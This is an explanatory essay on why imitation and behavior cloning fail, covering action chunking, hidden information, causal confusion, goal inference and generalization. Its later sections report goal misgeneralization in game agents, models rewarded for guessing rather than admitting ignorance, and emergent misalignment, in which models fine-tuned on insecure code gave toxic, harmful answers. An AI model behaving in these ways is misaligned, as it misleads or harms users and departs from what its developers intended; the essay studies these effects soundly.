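*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why action chunking, in which a robot carries out several predicted actions before looking again, can keep errors from growing. A policy that reacts at every step may overcorrect by more each time. During a chunk the policy does not react to its latest error, and in a stable system the error fades in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple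 of the copying error, and the constant does not depend on the length of the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry them out. Predicting ten actions and then looking again after the first one gives no such protection.

The main assumption is that the system is stable without the policy's help. Many robot arms meet it because the policy outputs a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and cancels small disturbances on the way. A policy that sets the forces in the joints directly has no such controller beneath it, and chunking may then make the errors worse.

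For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. While the expert performs the task, a computer adds small random disturbances to the commands that reach the machine but records the commands the expert intended. The disturbances repeatedly push the expert slightly off course, so the recordings include recoveries. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but his corrections had to be calculated, whereas here the expert supplies them. The disturbances also push the system furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive, which is where a copy most needs guidance.

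Their guarantee assumes smooth dynamics and an expert who can bring the system back after a small push. It also requires some undisturbed demonstrations, because a policy trained only on disturbed runs can learn a slightly wrong path. Unlike DAgger, the method collects all its data before training starts. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it did about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. The drawback is that someone has to disturb a working machine on purpose, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so in a car on a public road.

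### The dispute over why chunking helps

Zhang and colleagues proved that chunking can stop errors from growing. Their theorem doesn't establish that this is why chunking helps real robots, and two papers from August 2026 argue that other causes play a large part.

A common explanation for why chunking helps is that it reduces the number of decisions, and so the chances to go wrong. A robot that commits to ten actions at a time makes only ten decisions in a 100-step task. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* with a "delayed policy", which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. If chunking helped because it reduced the number of decisions, the delayed policy should have done badly. Instead, it succeeded in 94 percent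 of attempts on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, compared with 89 percent for chunking policies and 69 percent for ordinary one-step policies.

Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old observations help. First, the robot had accumulated less error a few steps ago, so an older view is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. They prove that, in the worst case, delay slows the growth of errors as much as chunking does, provided the policy can predict the demonstrator's actions that far ahead. Second, people do not act only on what they currently see. In one task, the demonstrators moved the robot's hand to a drawer handle and paused there before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current view does not show whether the hand has just arrived or has waited long enough. A delayed policy still receives views of the hand approaching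 and can use them to time the pull.

Delay explained only part of chunking's advantage. On Tool Hang, a harder simulated task, the delayed policy succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and the chunking policy in 75 percent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an averaging effect. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from many different earlier moments, so it acts like a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. When the researchers chose the delay at random at every step, so that the robot drew on all of these predictions, success rose to 72 percent. The same approach matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm. However, their robots chose actions 15 to 20 times a second, and at 50 to 60 times a second, delay alone could no longer replace chunking.

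Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the demonstrator's use of the past. They trained policies that saw only the two most recent camera frames, and varied how many actions the robot carried out before checking the camera again. With human demonstrations, a moderate number of actions worked best on all four simulated tasks. When the demonstrations came from programs that acted only on the current and previous moment, policies did best if they checked the camera after every action or almost every action. But when the researchers gave one of these programs some human-like habits, such as waiting for a hidden number of steps and repeating small alignment movements, a moderate number of actions again worked best.

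To measure the role of compounding error, Zeng and colleagues used a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg onto a table. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simple program did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests compounding error mattered. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, extra data made little difference to the best number of actions to carry out at a time. They also tried three rounds of a DAgger variant in which an expert takes over after the policy goes wrong. This improved basic skills such as inserting the leg, but policies that had learned from the program with human-like habits still got stuck repeating their alignment movements. The corrections came from an expert with the same habits, so they contained the same ambiguity.

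The two papers agree that people's reliance on the past is part of the explanation, but not on how large a part. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking often helped even on tasks where a one-step policy could predict the demonstrator just as well, and they conclude that compounding error remains important. The amount of data may explain some of the difference. Libero-90 has only 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error mattered with 100. Their direct comparison of the two causes covers a single task, so it cannot establish which is larger in general. Neither paper contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who proved that chunking is sufficient under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary.

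Zeng and colleagues conclude that the policy should have a longer memory and take new observations more often. With 16 to 20 frames of history, the policies trained on human demonstrations of the table task did best when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. However, a policy with a longer memory needs more demonstrations to learn which parts of the past matter. Its memory also holds only what the cameras recorded, and a demonstrator may know things that no recording contains. This missing knowledge is a separate cause of failure from compounding error. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, show that when events are partly random, copying such an expert can leave an error that no amount of further copying removes.

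## What a demonstration does not record

If a driver brakes on hearing a siren and the training data consists only of camera images, a thousand more recordings will add examples of braking but not the sound that prompted it. A recording may also not show which of the visible things prompted an action, or what the demonstrator wanted to achieve. It also can't contain a skill the demonstrator can't perform through the robot's controls.

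### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that see less than their demonstrators, and calls the resulting difference between the demonstrator's policy and the copy the imitation gap. One example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there, while the learner starts in the middle and sees only a short distance. The demonstrator goes left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, and the learner sees nothing that distinguishes the two cases. The policy with the lowest loss therefore gives each direction a probability of 0.5 at every step until an end comes into view. A learner following this policy takes 100 steps on average to get ten steps from the middle. A sensible person would pick a direction, walk until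 the end was visible, and turn back if the goal was not there. The demonstrations never include this kind of search because the demonstrator already knows where the goal is.

Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If $S$ is the full situation and $f(S)$ is the part of it that the learner sees, the best possible copy is

$$\pi^{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{demonstrator}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

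When the learner observes $o$, it gives each action the average probability that the demonstrator gave it across all situations that look like $o$. More demonstrations make the learner's estimate of this average more accurate but don't change the average itself.

Averaging can do harm. In another of their examples, a learner faces four doors. One opens with a long code and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2 each, and their positions change every time. The demonstrator knows where the 2 points are and always opens that door. The learner doesn't know, so it imitates the demonstrator by picking one of the three at random and averages −0.67 points. It could have earned 1 point every time by entering the code, but the demonstrator never used that door. Later reinforcement learning would struggle to fix the policy, because the learner would have to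 find the code by chance.

### FetchMan and its hidden counter

Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered the imitation gap in *FetchMan*, when they taught a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. Their demonstrator was a script that controlled a simulated robot. The script had access to the bowl's exact position and a counter that tracked its current phase, such as reaching, closing the gripper or lifting. The policy received only two camera images and readings of the robot's posture. It had no counter or memory, so it had to infer from a single moment whether the script would have kept walking or started to reach.

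The copy fetched the bowl in 40 percent of 100 simulated test runs after training on 5,000 demonstrations, and in 67 percent after training on either 50,000 or 150,000. It tended to grasp as soon as the bowl was nearby, and missed because the bowl was still too far away. DAgger was a poor fit because the script would have used the same hidden counter to label the new situations.

Rayyan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The simulated robot made eight attempts from each starting point and earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its success rate in simulation rose from 67 to 83 percent, and it learned to walk closer before reaching. On a real robot, with no real-world training data, success rose from 17 of 30 trials (56.7 percent) to 22 of 30 (73.3 percent). That difference is small enough to be partly chance, so the simulated result is stronger evidence. The demonstrations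 still mattered, because the copy that had seen only 5,000 of them never got above 42 percent with the same reinforcement learning.

Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to the hidden counter. When the robot started within reach of the bowl, reinforcement learning barely changed its success rate in simulation (75 percent before and 79 percent after), so most of the gain came from the switch between walking and grasping. This supports their explanation, but reinforcement learning could also have corrected other faults, including compounding error. The researchers lacked the computing power for a more direct test, which would have given the policy a short memory from which it might have inferred the phase. They also say that copying leveled off below the demonstrator, but they do not report how often the script itself succeeded.

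### Recording the search

The imitation gap also appears with human demonstrators. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, placed a block outside a robot's initial view and had operators pick it up with the robot's nearer hand. The team used the recordings to fine-tune π0.5, an existing robot model, and ran 30 trials for each way of demonstrating:

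| How the operator demonstrated | Policy chose the nearer hand | Policy moved the block successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand | 100% | 60% |

Restricting operators to the robot's view helped little while they still knew the answer. The policy improved when the recordings included the search, which the corridor demonstrations lacked. *EgoReveal* (2026) applies the same idea to first-person recordings of people, from which a robot learns to move its camera until a partly hidden object is visible. Both approaches work only if someone notices that information is missing and the robot can find it by looking.

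If the demonstrator is a program, engineers can change the program instead. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalizes the demonstrator during its own training for actions that the learner cannot predict from its more limited view. Weihs and colleagues change how the learner trains instead. The learner imitates when its view is enough to predict the demonstrator's action, and otherwise relies mostly on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires a reward and a safe place to practice, and a fixed set of recordings provides neither.

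### Which observation caused the action

Sometimes a recording includes the cause of an action but doesn't identify it as the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two policies that learn from the same drives. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. The policy with more information drives worse, because it learns to brake when the light is on.

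Ordinary training does not correct this mistake. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds at a time and the camera takes ten images a second. The light is already on in about 29 of every 30 images that show braking, so "brake when the light is on" predicts nearly every action correctly. The rule does just as well on recordings held back for testing, because the light and the braking go together there too. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light never starts braking.

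The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the idea in five simulated tasks with computer-generated demonstrations. They added the previous action to the policy's input. In the video game Pong, for example, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this input predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, and in Pong they did so better than policies without it. But when performing the tasks, they either needed many more demonstrations to match the policies without it or never matched them.

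De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrator better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, and de Haan and colleagues, not Wang's team, attributed the result to causal confusion.

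This can be true even though Zeng and colleagues found that a longer memory helps robots. The past contains information the demonstrator used, such as how long the robot's hand has waited at a drawer handle. It also contains the demonstrator's previous actions, which predict the next one without causing it. A policy can learn to rely on either.

Someone has to intervene to find the real cause. If an engineer switches the brake light on and the driver doesn't brake, the light does not cause braking. In causal inference notation, behavior cloning learns $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of action $A$ when the driver happens to see $X$. A policy that will control the car needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of $A$ when someone sets $X$ from outside.

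De Haan and colleagues built a learner that does something similar. They trained one network to act on any subset of its input features, then searched for the subset the demonstrator used. To compare subsets, they either let the policy perform the task and added up its reward, or asked the expert about situations in which the subsets led to different actions. Using rewards, the method found the true causes in two simple control tasks after tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost performance in Pong. Asking the expert worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The method must first divide an image into separate features. De Haan and colleagues did not test it on realistic driving.

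*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that a policy also handles misleading inputs of this kind better when it plans ahead while acting. Covering the dashboard is simpler, but someone must first suspect that the light is misleading the policy.

### Why behavior does not reveal the goal

A recording does not show which movements served a purpose. In the Maniformer study, researchers trained policies on demonstrations of moving blocks, and replaced up to 80 percent of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. This made the operators' average wrist path 21.5 centimeters longer. The policy copied about 90 percent of that wasted distance, with its own path growing by 19.4 centimeters.

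A learner that knew the goal could leave out the detours. But inferring the goal from behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, is difficult because the same behavior fits many goals. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that any behavior fits a reward of zero for everything, because then no action is better than any other.

The problem gets worse if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together they produce the person's policy:

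$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behavior. Take the chef who adds a ladle of stock to the risotto every two minutes. All of these descriptions predict the same movements:

| What the chef wants | How the chef acts on it |
|---|---|
| A good risotto | Competently, with occasional lapses |
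| A bad risotto | Pursues the opposite of the goal, with the same lapses |
| To make exactly these movements | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Makes these movements whatever the goal |

Watching the chef for longer would not settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The last two descriptions in the table are among the simplest because they need little more than a list of what the chef does, while a realistic account also has to describe the chef's biases. Describing a chef who wants a bad risotto is about as simple as describing one who wants a good one, since turning one description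 into the other only means reversing both the goal and the planner. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because it depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and researchers have not agreed on what that means.

Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has to add assumptions about how people act. The early methods assumed that the demonstrator does what is best. A later and more common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often but not always:

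$$P(\text{option}) \propto e^{\text{value of the option}}$$

One way to infer people's goals from their behavior is to assume that the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its value. If one route home is worth 2 and another is worth 1, a person who fits this assumption takes the better route about 73 percent of the time. The assumption works well for random slips, which tend to cancel out over many observations, but badly for mistakes that people repeat. Someone who wants to sleep but looks at a phone until one in the morning every night will appear to value the phone more than sleep. Some methods infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the goal, but researchers still have to decide which biases to include, and so which behavior counts as a mistake.

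Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods perform well on many well-defined problems. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. Meltzoff's toddlers may have relied on such an assumption when they treated the slipping of the adult's hands as a mistake. A method that assumed the adult was perfectly competent would have inferred that he wanted his hands to slip.

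Asking people which of two behaviors they prefer gives a learner more direct evidence about goals than demonstrations do, but it can also mislead the learner. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners inferred the wrong reward function even from many comparisons.

### Skills that the operator cannot show

A robot's wrist can turn through several full revolutions and a person's cannot, so an operator whose hand movements control the robot has trouble demonstrating how to unscrew a cap. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator hand this part of the task to a prewritten routine. The operator positions the gripper over the cap and triggers the routine, which turns the cap, releases it, turns back, grips again and finally lifts. The recording includes the trigger, so the policy can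 learn when to start the routine.

On a real robot, this policy removed the cap in 14 of 21 attempts (67 percent). A policy that learned from the same demonstrations but had to reproduce the turning itself succeeded in 8 of 21 (38 percent). It would turn the cap once or twice and then lift while the cap was still screwed on, because a closed cap and a cap that has turned once look nearly the same to the camera. Part of its difficulty was therefore that it had no count of the turns it had already made. Van Haastregt and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for so few attempts. The comparison also does not show how much an operator could have taught without the routine, since every demonstration used it.

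Their simulations are better evidence on that question, because they began with recordings of people who had no such help. In one task, the robot had to fit a nut over a peg using only a camera on its wrist. Van Haastregt and colleagues replaced part of each recording with an automatic move to a position above the peg, and the success rate rose from 37 to 53 percent, with 1,500 attempts in each condition. A policy that learned from the altered recordings but could not trigger the automatic move succeeded only 30 percent of the time. On this task, the improvement came from handing control to the routine rather than from better examples. The programmer supplies that part of the skill and has to write a routine for each task. The routines also do not correct themselves, so one that starts in the wrong place usually fails.

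A better display can help when a skill is merely awkward to demonstrate. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices tried to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Those who saw the whole hand succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts, while those who saw only points at the joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 441 of 600. Four experts who saw the whole hand succeeded in 360 of 400.

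However, easier demonstrations did not always produce a better policy. Of the three displays novices used, the highlighted one led to the worst result (46 percent) when the policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene, but the best (57 percent) when it received the positions of the points instead. The size of this effect is uncertain because each display had only six novices and the two kinds of policy also differed in network design. But the effect fits the experiments with the hidden block, where the value of a demonstration also depended on the information the policy received.

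### Facts that a language model does not have

Supervised fine-tuning can create a similar gap in text. A person writing an example answer may know, or look up, the year a bridge opened. Fine-tuning then trains the model to give that year. If the model didn't learn the fact in pretraining, it can't report something it knows, as the writer did. It can only memorize the year, and it may also learn to give confident, specific answers when it has no basis for them.

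Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by whether PaLM 2-M, a Google language model, could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned more of the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including questions about facts it had known before. A model that had learned to guess would be expected to do this, but the experiment did not establish why the wrong answers increased. Stopping the training early or removing the unknown facts prevented much of the damage, but removing them requires first testing the model on every example.

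Another remedy is to change the example answers. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its training were answered. If the answer in those examples is "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer. But the same examples would teach a better-informed model to deny knowing things it knows. The right demonstration therefore depends on what a particular model knows, which the person writing it usually cannot see.

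A model that has learned to admit ignorance may also lose the habit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A model that guesses will then score higher on average than one that admits it does not know, so developers who aim for high scores have a reason to favor guessing.

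## Whether machines draw the same rule from the same examples

Even a recording that contains everything the demonstrator knew can fit more than one rule. Suppose a system learns to sort objects from examples in which every object to keep is a red ball and every object to throw away is a blue cube. Four rules fit these examples perfectly, and they differ only on objects that the examples leave out:

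| Rule | Red ball | Blue cube | Red cube | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep red things | Keep | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| Keep round things | Keep | Discard | Discard | Keep |
| Keep things that are red and round | Keep | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Keep things that are red or round | Keep | Discard | Keep | Keep |

More red balls and blue cubes would not help to choose among the four rules, because all four treat them the same way. Each kind of object missing from the examples doubles the number of rules that fit. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of object. Even if the training set covers 1,000 of them, $2^{24}$ rules, or about 17 million, still fit.

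A learner that meets a red cube has to do something with it, and its existing preferences, which researchers call inductive biases, decide what. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $D$ stands for the examples, then

$$\frac{P(\text{red rule}\mid D)}{P(\text{round rule}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{red rule})}{P(D\mid\text{round rule})}\times\frac{P(\text{red rule})}{P(\text{round rule})}$$

Both rules predict every example correctly, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A learner that starts with odds of three to one that color matters rather than shape will therefore have the same odds after a million such examples. Nobody writes these odds into a neural network, but its design, training method and earlier training have the same effect.

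Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a choice much like the one involving the red cube. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, favoring color over shape. Neither choice was wrong, because nothing in its training had separated the two features.

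### What people bring to a new game

People rarely notice how many rules fit what they see, because experience has already excluded most of them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior experience helps by building a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players only to finish quickly using the arrow keys. They changed how the game looked without changing how it worked, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

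| Change to the game's appearance | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain colored blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects look misleading, such as coins for the enemy and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| As in the previous row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
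| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks covering the platforms | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Many players quit the hardest version before finishing, and the researchers raised the pay to encourage people to stay. The averages for that version may therefore describe the more persistent players. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first, so players of the original had been using the look of a key and a door to guess what they were supposed to do.

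To check whether the altered games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on smaller versions of them. In a simple game that people finished in about 3,000 key presses, the agent needed about 4 million. Changing the look of that game roughly doubled the number of key presses people needed but made little difference to the agent. Hiding the identity of objects, their positions among decoys, or which surfaces could support the player didn't slow the agent significantly either. However, it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this reliance on visual similarity to the agent's convolutional network, a design that processes every part of an image in the same way.

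Human preferences can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, walked straight to the princess and ended the game, missing rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward as the players did.

Neither the players nor the agent learned from demonstrations, so the study doesn't compare what they would learn from the same recording, but it suggests why the lessons could differ. A person who watches someone fetch a key and open a door already knows what keys are for, while a network trained from scratch has only a sequence of images and actions.

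### Training a network to generalize as people do

Some of these preferences can be learned. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, invented a small language whose instructions stand for rows of colored circles. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The researchers showed 25 people 14 examples and asked for the meaning of 10 new instructions, some longer than any in the examples. People gave exactly the right circles 80.7 percent of the time.

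Their mistakes showed a pattern. About a quarter of the wrong answers gave each word exactly one circle, as if "fep" were the name of another color. In a separate test, 29 people guessed the meaning of invented phrases without seeing any examples, and 27 gave every phrase a different meaning. People evidently expect certain kinds of rules before they learn anything about a language.

Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer, the network design behind most language models, on 100,000 practice tasks. Each task had its own randomly generated language, so the network could not memorize what "dax" meant and had to work it out from the examples in that task. On the language that people had learned, which was not among the practice tasks, the best network got 82.4 percent right when it sampled its answers. It also made human-like mistakes, but the researchers had put such mistakes into its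 practice answers at about the rate that people made them. A program, rather than people, supplied the correct practice answers.

Practice in which word meanings kept changing made a large difference to what the same network design learned from one example. On a standard test called SCAN, a network is shown once how to carry out "jump" and must then follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". A network with ordinary training failed on 99 percent of these instructions, while one that had practiced with changing meanings failed on 0.2 percent. The second network still failed every time on a version of SCAN that required longer answers than it had practiced. It had learned to generalize in a human-like way, but only on the kinds of problems it had practiced.

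Language models get their preferences from a far larger and less controlled body of text, and those preferences may not match people's. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested how people and models generalize a new verb after seeing it in an active sentence. If someone hears that a dog "gorped" a ball, they can infer that the ball "was gorped" without knowing what gorping is. Human participants almost always made this inference, even with no explicit evidence about the verb's meaning. The language models generalized differently, in both degree and kind. The participants may have treated the experiment as a grammar puzzle rather than as ordinary language, but they would still have needed to know the pattern to solve it.

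### Right answers from unintended rules

A learner can solve a new problem correctly without having found the intended rule. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few colored grids before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked three models for the finished grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids as tables of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a color. The researchers compared the models' responses with answers and rules that people had given in an earlier study, where they saw the puzzles as pictures.

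In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fits every example, but it treats arbitrary color codes as quantities, and it led to the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common values, put them in order, and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

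| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | About 7% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 76% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55% | About 19% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but the rules each gave suggest that o3 more often found a narrower rule instead of the abstract one. People also referred to objects and shapes more often in their rules, while the models referred more often to cells, rows and values.

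A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, its grid followed from that rule. The human figure is less certain because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19 percent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human share of unintended rules would rise to about 26 percent, close to o3's. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only a little over half of the cases they could compare.

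Accuracy can also understate how well a model understands the puzzles. When o3 received pictures instead of numbers, it often understood the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. It stated the rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 percent.

These models are now well behind the strongest ones. Beger and colleagues did not repeat the rule analysis with newer models, but they ran a small test on GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten numbers in ARC puzzles with ten symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves every intended rule unchanged. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on the original ARC puzzles and from 23 to 15 percent on the harder second set. They think the model had adapted to the number format through training on ARC puzzles and might have been using numerical shortcuts. The test can't rule out that the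 model just finds rows of punctuation harder to read.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, in text games with hidden rules. It measured how well each player could state the rules and how efficiently they played. The two measures were more strongly correlated in people (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking) than in models (0.54). Models that stated the rules well tended to play better, so they had learned something general. But a model could sometimes succeed without finding the rule, for instance by looking up a similar example it had seen.

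None of these results isolates the effect of human examples, because reasoning models such as o3 are also trained with reinforcement learning. This training rewards a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it isn't what the puzzle's designer intended.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An unintended rule that a network learns in training can govern its later behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skillfully.

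This was reinforcement learning with no human examples, and the reward exactly matched what the researchers wanted. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, just as color and shape went together in the red balls example. Copying a skilled human player on the same levels would leave the same ambiguity, because the player would also run right every time.

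Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn the substitute goal when it is easier to detect or gives more frequent feedback than the real one. In another of their games, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

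Observers can also easily misjudge which rule an agent has learned. The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right. When the researchers tested this by letting the character pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Yet a second network, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps train the one controlling the character, gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall. The two networks had learned different rules from the same experience, though they were trained together, and neither rule was the intended one.

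The remedy was to add examples in which the rules lead to different actions. The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In a maze with a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. A few informative examples can correct an error that thousands of redundant ones leave in place, but choosing them requires knowing which rules the agent might confuse.

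### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Language models can also draw an unintended lesson from example answers, and that lesson can affect their answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

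The controls in Betley and colleagues' experiments matter more than the main result because they show that what a model learned from insecure code depended on the context in which the code appeared. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become harmful, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code framed as educational, for example by a request for flawed code to use in teaching, did not become harmful either, so insecure code was not enough by itself.

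That makes sense if one asks what kind of assistant would have written these answers. Insecure code in reply to an ordinary request fits the rule "write code with flaws", but it also fits "be an assistant that means harm". When a user asks for flawed code to show to students, a helpful assistant would supply it, so the example gives no reason to infer bad intentions. A person would probably also distinguish the two cases by working out what the assistant was trying to do, as toddlers do with adults.

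Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect and found that harmless examples can also cause it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model began to give some misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model still treats the odd answers as a sign of ill will and moves away from its usual helpful character. Few people would infer malice from such tastes, so this is one of the clearer cases in which a machine and a person would draw different lessons from the same examples.

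In these experiments, the models learned the unwanted lesson by imitating example answers, since that is how supervised fine-tuning works. But any connection they made between insecure code and malice must have come from earlier training.

### Changing the instruction to change the lesson

If the context decides what a model learns from an answer, changing the context should change the lesson. Tan and colleagues tested this with a technique called inoculation prompting. They rewrote the answers to short math questions in Spanish and in all capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and it learned both habits. They repeated the training twice with the same answers, adding an instruction before each example. In one version the instruction was: "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed it and asked ordinary questions, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.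 In the other version the instruction was about capitals, and the model learned to answer in Spanish without them.

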